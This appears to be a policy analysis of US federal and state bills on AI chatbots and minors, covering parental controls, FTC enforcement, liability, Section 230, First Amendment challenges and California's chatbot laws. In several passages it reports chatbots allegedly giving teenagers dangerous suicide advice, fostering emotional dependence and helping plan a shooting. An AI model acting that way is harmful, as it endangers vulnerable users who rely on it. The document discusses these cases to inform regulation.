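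Supporters can reply that parents usually know far more about their child than a chatbot company does. A parent can often tell whether a bleak story is homework or a sign of a change in mood, and can take the child to a doctor or stay with them overnight. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only after he died. A timely alert would have given them a chance to intervene, though they might not have been able to save him. Ambrose argues that parental controls also accommodate differences between families better than bans or uniform restrictions do.

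That is a strong argument for telling parents about emergencies and letting them set limits for young children, but a much weaker one for letting them read everything a 17-year-old has written. The CHATBOT Act combines these powers, so a parent who wants crisis alerts must take a family account that also gives access to the full conversation record. Congress could separate them by letting parents of older teenagers receive alerts without seeing the conversations.

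California's law on counselling offers a model for the hardest cases. It allows minors aged 12 and over to consent to some mental health counselling if the professional considers them mature enough. The professional must involve a parent unless, after talking to the minor, they judge that this would be inappropriate. Chatbot companies could have trained staff make a similar decision before alerting a parent, and contact another trusted adult or an emergency service if a parent was the danger. This would cost more and take longer than sending an automatic message, so the company would need enough staff to review urgent conversations at night.

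## Penalties, duty of care and the right to sue

Most of the chatbot bills leave enforcement to government lawyers, while families who sue over a death rely on state injury law, which predates chatbots. Two other proposals, the AI LEAD Act and the People-First Chatbot Act, would give families a federal right to sue.

### Who can take a company to court

The FTC can already sue chatbot companies over unfair or deceptive practices. EPIC, a privacy organisation, lists this among other existing powers in a guide for enforcers. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as whether an app is safe for teenagers. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. But under this general power it usually cannot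 fine a company for a first offence. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

The KIDS Act would allow fines from the start, because a violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. The maximum fine for such a breach was $53,088 in 2025, and the total could grow quickly if each child counted as a separate violation. To collect a fine, the FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. Taxpayers fund these cases and the Treasury keeps the fines, so a bereaved family would receive none of the money.

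State attorneys general could also sue under the KIDS Act, after notifying the FTC and giving it a chance to join. They could seek damages for residents, so some of the money might reach families. State taxpayers normally pay for the case, though states sometimes hire private firms for a share of the winnings. Companies already face some risk without a new federal law. States can sue under their own consumer protection laws, as eight did against OpenAI in October, and Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) mentions cases that social media companies had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

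Criminal cases under the GUARD Act would be harder to win than civil ones, because federal prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company knew, or recklessly disregarded, what its chatbot did. The fine of up to $250,000 per offence would be small for a company like OpenAI, but a conviction could help families who sue, because a company usually cannot deny in a later civil case what a criminal court has established. Few state legislators have chosen criminal penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most of the chatbot bills it reviewed relied on attorneys general for enforcement, a sizeable minority let individuals sue, and only a few created crimes.

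A family has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, but this includes showing that the chatbot helped cause the harm. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. Injury lawyers often work for about a third of any award and nothing if they lose, so they prefer cases with a full chat record, a serious injury and a company that can pay. A child who became dependent on a chatbot but recovered might not find a lawyer.

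The KIDS Act gives families no new right to sue, but it expressly preserves state injury and product liability law, so they could still sue as they do now.

### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without first accusing any company of breaking the law. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, had pressed for a study of how companion chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health. She cited reports that employees might have warned that their companies were doing too little to protect young users.

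The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry or brought a case based on it. Its earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, so a report could easily come after Congress has acted. The inquiry could still matter in court, because the orders asked how companies test for harm before and after releasing a chatbot, and the answers could show what each company knew.

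### Duty of care or reasonable policies

The Senate and the House disagree about what online platforms should owe to minors. KOSA, the Senate bill, would require platforms to use reasonable care to prevent and reduce certain harms when designing features. The KIDS Act, the House bill, would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. In principle, a company meets a duty of care like KOSA's if it designed its product carefully enough, whereas it meets a policy requirement if it has a reasonable system for dealing with a problem.

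The KIDS Act has separate rules for social platforms and chatbots. The table compares both sets of rules with the amended KOSA, using the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) and the text prepared for the House vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7757* (2026).

| | KOSA | KIDS Act: platforms | KIDS Act: chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Social media, games, messaging and video streaming | Mainly social media | Chatbots offered to consumers |
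| Main duty | Reasonable care in design | Reasonable policies | Reasonable policies and set notices |
| Suicide and self-harm | Duty covers suicidal behaviours | Not on the list of harms | Hotline details when a minor raises suicide |
| Compulsive use | Duty covers it | Controls that limit features encouraging it | Advice to take a break after three hours |
| Independent audit | Not compared here | Yearly | None |

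Forty state attorneys general backed the Senate bill in February. *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill* (2026) reports that they faulted the House version for lacking a meaningful duty of care. Companies tend to prefer the House approach. An industry source told Roll Call that businesses were more familiar with a "reasonable" standard and that the duty of care was less tested.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, claimed in June that the House bill would let social media companies get lawsuits thrown out. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, made a similar argument, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The clause preserving state injury law makes that outcome unlikely, although companies could still tell a jury they had met the federal standard.

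### Whether KOSA covers chatbots

KOSA may not apply to ChatGPT. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as introduced that May, defines an "online platform" as one that predominantly provides a community forum for content made by users, which ChatGPT does not. The bill also covers messaging applications without defining them, but most people would take that to mean apps for talking to other people. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that the amended bill covers the same broad categories.

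Character.AI is a closer case, because its users publish characters for one another. KOSA applies most clearly to a chatbot inside a social network, such as Meta AI in Instagram. Instagram is a covered platform, and the 2025 text defines a "design feature" as any component that encourages minors to use the platform more. The CHATBOT Act has nearly the opposite gap, since it covers ChatGPT but might miss a chatbot inside Instagram.

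Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, has put a separate duty of care for chatbot developers in another bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which suggests that KOSA does not clearly cover them. OpenAI endorsed KOSA in May (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), but the endorsement commits the company to much less if the bill does not cover its main product.

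### A company that knew its policy failed

Suppose a company has a written policy that its chatbot must refuse to help with suicide and must offer a hotline. Its tests show that the chatbot nearly always follows this policy in short conversations but gives dangerous answers in one in ten long conversations. Engineers propose a fix that would halve the failures. The company postpones the fix because it would slow the chatbot down, and a 15-year-old then receives dangerous advice.

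If KOSA covered this company, officials would have a strong case. KOSA lists suicidal behaviour among its harms, the tests made the danger foreseeable, and the company had a practical way to reduce it. The written policy would be a poor defence, since the company knew it was not working.

The company's better defence would be that a dangerous answer is not a "design feature". Officials would need to connect the failure to something that encouraged longer use, such as memory or a personalised character. The 2025 text also does not require platforms to stop minors from specifically requesting content. That exception makes sense for a search engine, but almost everything a chatbot writes responds to a request.

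Under the KIDS Act's chatbot rules, the failed policy would not itself be a violation, because the bill does not require a policy on self-harm. However careful the company had been, it would break the law if the chatbot did not give the hotline number when the teenager raised suicide. But if the chatbot gave the number and then the dangerous advice, the company would have met that requirement.

Adding self-harm to the KIDS Act's list would remove much of the difference between requiring "care" and requiring "policies". Officials could argue that a policy is not reasonable if the company knows it fails and has put off a workable fix. For chatbots, the omission of self-harm therefore matters more than the choice between "care" and "policies", which has dominated the debate. Someone would still have to discover the test results, and the bill's yearly audits apply to social platforms, not chatbots.

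### Product liability for a conversation

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. In many states, the injured person must show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. A safer chatbot might end a dangerous conversation or alert a parent. In California, a family can instead show that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

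In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew or should have known about a risk, that it did not adequately warn its customers, and that a proper warning would have made a difference. A notice that safeguards weaken in long conversations might persuade a parent to set a time limit, but a suicidal teenager would probably ignore it.

These claims assume that a chatbot is a product. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway allowed product claims over defects in the Character.AI app, but not those based on ideas or expression within it. That distinction works for a missing age check, but it is harder to apply when the alleged defect is that the chatbot wrote something dangerous, because the words are both expression and a result of the design.

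### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone on a forum urges another user to die, that user's family usually cannot sue the forum as though it had written the message. The protection covers only information that someone else provided, so a company that helped create the content, even in part, can be liable for it.

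The argument against protecting chatbot companies is that nobody else wrote the chatbot's reply. Graw Leary (2025) told senators that character apps adapt to their users and create their own content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not cover generative AI.

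A company could answer that a model produces its replies from other people's writing and the user's own prompt. This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a web page, as a search engine does, and much weaker when it advises a particular teenager about his mother. Character.AI could also attribute some of a character's behaviour to the users who write its characters' descriptions.

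Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, so her ruling did not settle whether the law protects chatbot companies. Families can also avoid much of that dispute by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's driving speed. The parents claimed that the filter itself encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, and their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

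Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would repeal Section 230. ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) criticises the bill for including controversial measures that have little to do with AI. Repeal would expose every forum and review site to new lawsuits. Congress could address chatbots more narrowly by specifying that Section 230 does not protect text generated by a company's own AI. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an exception for generative AI in 2023, but it did not pass.

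### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle in law that AI systems are products. People could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or, under strict liability, a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

Several provisions answer defences that chatbot companies have already used:

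- The bill's definition of design includes unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not escape liability by saying it never intended a harmful reply.
- Strict liability covers misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. OpenAI has blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse.
- Companies could not use their terms of service to choose where a customer must sue or to limit liability unreasonably. Character.AI had relied on such terms against a Texas mother.
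- Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

Families would still have to prove causation, and if they claimed careless design, they would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill does not mention Section 230, so companies could still raise it as a defense.

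The Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the death it concerns happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could be unfair to companies. That objection is stronger where the Act would create a new duty than where state law already imposed the same one.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

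Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law covering users of all ages, for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version on 9 July, according to EPIC (2026). Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that more than 70 organisations had backed the model and that legislators had introduced it in seven states.

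The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would go further than the AI LEAD Act. A user injured by using a chatbot could recover damages even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Unlike ordinary strict liability, the bill does not expressly require proof of a defect. Read literally, it could make a company pay for an injury that no feasible design would have prevented. The bill gives this claim to "a user", so it is unclear whether parents could bring it after a child's death.

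The bill would separately require companies to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, emotional dependence or compulsive use for minors. A person injured by a violation could recover actual damages plus at least $50,000, rising to $100,000 for dependence or compulsive use and $250,000 for the most serious harms. A court could multiply the award by up to five if the company acted knowingly. The court would also have to order a losing company to pay the plaintiff's legal costs, which would make smaller cases worthwhile for lawyers. The federal bill is tougher on this point than the model bill, which does not let individuals sue for breaches of its design rule.

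### Would companies shut minors out?

Companies fear that open-ended liability would make young users too expensive to serve. If a company earned $10 a year from each of 5 million teenagers, a single $50 million verdict would cancel out a year of that income. If no amount of care could protect the company, its safest choice would be to exclude minors. It could also train the chatbot to end any conversation about distress, since a jury would find it easier to blame the company for what the chatbot said than for its failure to help.

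Liability can drive companies out of a market as well as improve safety. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines led several manufacturers to stop making them, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that did not require families to prove fault. Congress might worry less about losing chatbots, since they do not protect public health as vaccines do.

Some consumer advocates are also cautious. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, Public Knowledge argues that some proposals seem misdirected or may duplicate existing law.

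In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) replies that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries, and that safety ratings gave carmakers something to compete on. She adds that a duty of care depends on what is reasonable, so courts would probably not hold a start-up to the same standard as a company with far more money. CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* says KOSA concerns how platforms design their products, not what people may say.

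These replies are persuasive for a duty of care, because a company could defend itself by showing that it had tested its chatbot and fixed the problems it found. A company might even breach that duty if its chatbot abruptly cut off suicidal teenagers. But the replies do not answer the objection to the People-First Chatbot Act, because a careful company could still have to pay under the Act.

Faced with lawsuits under existing law, Character.AI shut minors out of open-ended chats, but OpenAI built a teen version of ChatGPT.

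## Whether the Constitution lets Congress restrict chatbots for minors

Companies could challenge any of these bills under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". The same rule binds the states and limits the damages courts can award for speech, so rulings on state laws and private lawsuits help predict whether a federal chatbot law would survive. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Of the main proposals, a required notice that the chatbot is not human looks most likely to be upheld. A ban on AI companions for minors is much more vulnerable, and the age checks it would impose on adults are probably even more so.

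### The argument and the three tests

Opponents of the bills argue that chatbot output is protected speech, or at least something users have a right to receive, and that minors have speech rights too. They say the bills restrict this output because of what it expresses and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the hardest of the three tests judges use.

| Test | When judges usually apply it | What the government must show |
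|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its subject or message | The law serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive measure would work as well |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech only incidentally, or whatever its message | The law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict protected speech | The law is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |

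Laws usually fail strict scrutiny and survive rational basis review, so the choice of test often decides the case. Courts accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, so under strict scrutiny the two sides would argue mainly about whether chatbots cause the harm and whether Congress could prevent it with a narrower law.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so any First Amendment protection for its output depends on the rights of people. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) gives two grounds for that protection. The first is that developers make expressive choices, much as an editor does, when they select training data, set a model's aims and decide what it should refuse. The second is that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the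 Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign senders.

In a brief in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, EFF added that a chatbot's output also reflects the user's instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot to help draft a protest speech is using it to express her own views.

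The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, answers that speech requires human intention, while a model generates words by probability. The propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, but nobody at a chatbot company chooses the sentences a teenager reads.

Supporters of regulation also rely on the limits of *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) points out that the Court did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A companion chatbot that gives a teenager whatever reply will please him could resemble such a feed. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*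 (2026), he described personalised feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as protected speech.

The comparison is weaker for chatbots like ChatGPT, whose developers train them to follow detailed rules about content. Those rules look like an editor's standards, so a company that writes more safety rules may strengthen its claim to free speech protection.

Courts may not need to apply one rule to all chatbot output. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot replies are protected speech, and Verfassungsblog (2025) concluded that protection need not extend to every output.

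### What the Garcia order decided

The first judge to face the question, Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, left it open in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character.AI had asked her to dismiss Garcia's suit on free speech grounds, and she refused. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men who could not legally buy from it.

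But the company also had to show that the output of its chatbot, which ran on a large language model (LLM), was speech. It compared its characters to video game characters and people on social media, whose speech courts already protect. Conway asked how they were alike and found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a concurring opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

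The Tech Justice Law Project overstated the decision when it summarised it as a finding that the outputs are not protected. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed to the decision's words "at this stage" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence.

Bambauer observed in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Conway's decision to limit the product liability claims to the app's design avoids much of the speech defence. Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as part of that design.

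Character.AI sought permission to appeal immediately. The free speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell users. Conway denied the request, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before a higher court could review her order.

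Defamation cases have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But the First Amendment allows defamation suits against human speakers too, so letting this one proceed does not establish that AI output lacks protection. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025, in a Georgia court that applied a standard of fault the First Amendment requires for public figures. But *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, notes that the court did not decide whether the output was protected.

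Another case could produce a clearer answer. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes that suit as a potential test of how far states can regulate AI.

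### Minors' rights and the video game case

The main precedent on minors is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Earlier rulings had allowed states to keep some sexual material from children, but the Court refused to create a similar exception for violence.

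The Court applied strict scrutiny. The studies California cited showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and the effects were small. The law was too broad because it also applied to children whose parents did not object to the games, and too narrow because it did not restrict other violent media.

A judge who followed *Brown* would want evidence that chatbots cause the harm Congress hopes to prevent. Most existing surveys show only a correlation, as California's studies did in *Brown*. The families' chat records are more direct evidence, but no court has yet found that a chatbot caused one of the deaths.

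Supporters of the GUARD Act argue that AI companions differ from video games. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Blake Moore (2026), Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future wrote that chatbots pose emotional risks "qualitatively different from any prior consumer technology" and that the bill would "preserve constitutional freedoms". A companion can remember what a child has confided and respond to it in private, which a violent video game in 2011 could not do.

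*Brown* gives that argument some support. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned the Court not to assume that a new technology was just like an older one. Scalia, however, was not persuaded that games were special because players take part in the story. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he believed children had no right to receive speech without going through their parents. Even his view would not fully support the GUARD Act, which bans companions for children whether or not their parents approve.

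### Speech or product design

The third step in the argument is easiest to make against the GUARD Act. ITIF argues that the bill's companion ban restricts a wide range of speech because of its content and would probably fail in court. The bill's definition of a companion supports this criticism. A chatbot can qualify because its replies suggest affection, so an official might have to read them to know whether the law applies.

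Supporters can answer that Congress is regulating a product's design or a company's conduct. This argument works better for the Youth AI Privacy Act, whose limit on memory would apply no matter what a child had written about. Its bans on push notifications and rewards for time spent also have little to do with what a chatbot says.

Judges have disagreed about similar laws for social media. The California judge let the state restrict personalised feeds, but a federal court blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can harm users. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported that the court thought the law was likely to prohibit too much protected speech. In February 2026 another federal court blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked*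 (2026). These were early rulings, in which judges predict who will win, so the states could still win.

The Arkansas decision suggests that KOSA may also be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because its duty of care also concerns features that can harm users. If the harm comes from what a child reads, calling the source a "design feature" may not be enough to avoid strict scrutiny.

### Age checks after the Paxton decision

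In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that because states may keep such material from children, they may require proof of age. He wrote that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid an age check. Because the law burdened adults only incidentally, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan and two others would have applied strict scrutiny.

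*Paxton* would help Congress defend age checks for chatbots that offer erotic role-play, if the material met the legal definition of "harmful to minors." It would help much less with a companion chatbot that discusses friendship or homework, because minors generally have a right to receive non-sexual speech. Unless Congress can lawfully keep the companion from minors, it cannot use *Paxton*'s reasoning to make adults prove their age. Pedro (2025), in *If You Love Something, Let It Go*, expects legislators to extend age checks to chatbots but opposes such mandates, partly on First Amendment grounds.

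Some courts have nevertheless allowed age checks beyond pornography. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age verification and parental consent for social media while litigation continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it probably was not. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, sided with Ohio over its law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to use social media. Masnick and Gellis criticised the ruling in *Netchoice stories* and treated it as a sign that *Paxton*'s influence was spreading.

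In Nebraska the same month, Judge John Gerrard reached mostly the opposite conclusion. He blocked age verification and parental consent requirements for social media but let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor their child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). On that reasoning, the CHATBOT Act's monitoring tools would be safer from legal challenge than its requirement that teenagers get a parent's consent to open an account. Under the Ohio decision, even the consent requirement is defensible, so the Supreme Court may have to resolve the disagreement.

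### A notice that the chatbot is not human

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. This test is close to rational basis review. A brief notice that a chatbot is an AI system seems to fit it well.

A federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked Colorado's requirement that platforms tell minors about social media's effects on health, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). Researchers disagree about those effects, but a notice that ChatGPT is a machine would state an undisputed fact.

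Some critics object even to the disclosure requirement. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* argues that the GUARD Act would force chatbots to deliver a government message in every interaction, and FIRE has objected to similar reminders in state bills. A court might also decide that *Zauderer*, which concerned advertising, does not cover a conversation with a fictional character. One notice at the start, as in the reported GUARD Act, would be easier to defend than the half-hourly reminders in the October version.

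The bill's separate notice about professional services is less secure, because it could be untrue for a chatbot built for therapy.

### A ban on encouraging suicide

The First Amendment does not protect every harmful statement. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats, obscenity and defamation among the exceptions. Encouraging suicide does not fit neatly into any of these. Incitement must be both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and suicide is not a crime in most states.

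State courts have decided two similar cases about human speakers. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court heard the case of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on "encouraging" and "advising" suicide but kept the ban on "assisting" it, including through speech that directly enables a particular person's death. Five years later, Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide. It held that the First Amendment did not protect the words she used to commit the crime.

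These cases suggest that the Senate Judiciary Committee made the GUARD Act easier to defend constitutionally when it removed "encourages" and "promotes". "Coerces" is much closer than either word to what Carter did. The CHATBOT Act's phrase, "materially assisting suicide", resembles the part of Minnesota's law that survived and would be easier to defend than a ban on general encouragement.

Carter knew whom she was addressing and what she wanted him to do, but a chatbot company usually knows neither. The GUARD Act would punish a company for recklessness, but the incitement exception requires intent. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims would fail unless families could meet the incitement test. On that view, even the narrower offence could be unconstitutional in many cases.

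The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* also predicts that broad liability would make developers restrict their models' output. A law with a clear exception for prevention, education and fiction would allow more useful conversations and give judges less reason to strike it down.

### A ban on companions for minors

The companion ban would probably face strict scrutiny if courts treat chatbot output as speech. Congress would then need to explain why less restrictive measures would not work. Challengers could cite SAFE-Teen's finding that a simple instruction sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence. They could also propose parental consent as an alternative, which the GUARD Act does not allow, and argue that the ban may not cover general-purpose assistants like the one Adam Raine used.

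The government would answer that minors could still use other chatbots and that an instruction does not remove every danger. It could add that a company has little reason to weaken a relationship that keeps users coming back. Those arguments would matter more if a court treated simulated attachment as a product feature and applied intermediate scrutiny.

Barthold thinks the ban would fail strict scrutiny. Jung's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* makes a similar argument about minors' right to receive what chatbots produce, though it applies more strongly to a ban on all chatbots than to the reported bill. Kelly and others consider the GUARD Act constitutional. A ban limited to sexual companions would be more likely to survive because of *Paxton*, but it would not cover a character like Hero, whom Juliana Peralta told about her suicidal thoughts.

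### Age checks for adults

Adults have a stronger claim than minors to use companion chatbots without obstruction. If courts struck down the ban on companions for minors, the government would lose its main reason for checking users' ages. If courts upheld the ban, they might apply *Paxton*'s intermediate scrutiny to the age checks, but adults could still argue that the required proof of age was too burdensome.

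R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that blanket age verification is unconstitutional except in narrow circumstances such as adult websites. It criticizes the October version of the bill. The reported version requires age checks only for AI companions, so the government could argue that the burden is limited.

Adults could also object to losing their anonymity. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show why a device setting that identifies the user as a child could not protect minors equally well.

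## State chatbot laws and the dispute over federal override

By 1 September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Within the next two months, California and New York added much stricter ones, and some of their rules go further than most of the bills in Congress. A federal law could build on the state rules, replace them, or leave courts to decide which ones still apply.

### California's first law and its first year

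Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 243 covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose assistants too, because it depends on what a chatbot can do and not on how a company sells it. The law exempts customer-service bots, some voice-controlled speakers, and video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health.

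SB 243's main duty protects users of every age. A company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. Providing a hotline number is therefore not enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, but under the law a court could also ask what the company had done to prevent the harmful replies that allegedly followed.

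If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI system and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. During a "continuing" interaction, it must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not define "continuing", so a company could argue that each new chat restarts the three-hour period.

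Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum makes it easier to sue over a missing safeguard when the harm is hard to value in dollars. The KIDS Act has no equivalent.

Nobody can yet judge the law's first year from official figures, because companies do not have to file annual reports until July 2027. They will then report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbots had become better at detecting it, and companies do not have to estimate how many cases they missed.

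In September 2026, less than nine months after SB 243 took effect, California's legislators replaced its rules on minors without waiting for the reports.

### Adam's Law

The new law is named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

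The biggest change under Adam's Law is that a company must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Under SB 243, the rules for minors applied only if the company knew the user was a minor. For apps, companies can mostly rely on the age signal that California will require phones and computers to send. Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may have to prove their age another way, such as with a face scan or an identity document. The state's proposed regulations would not allow self-declared ages.

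Companies that admit children must assess a new chatbot's risks to them before releasing it, including the risk of severe psychological harm. They must turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default and submit to independent audits. According to the official summary of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand a copy of the audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents choosing a chatbot will not be able to compare audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

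Accounts of the crisis rules differ. Lecher writes that a company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, who are lawyers, write that when a threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If Eichen and Leong are right, a company could comply by giving the child a button that dials the hotline, and the parents might never find out.

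A company that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids nearly all these duties. It only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Some companies may find that cheaper than annual audits, which would give them a reason to exclude minors. Critics see the same incentive in the CHATBOT Act.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

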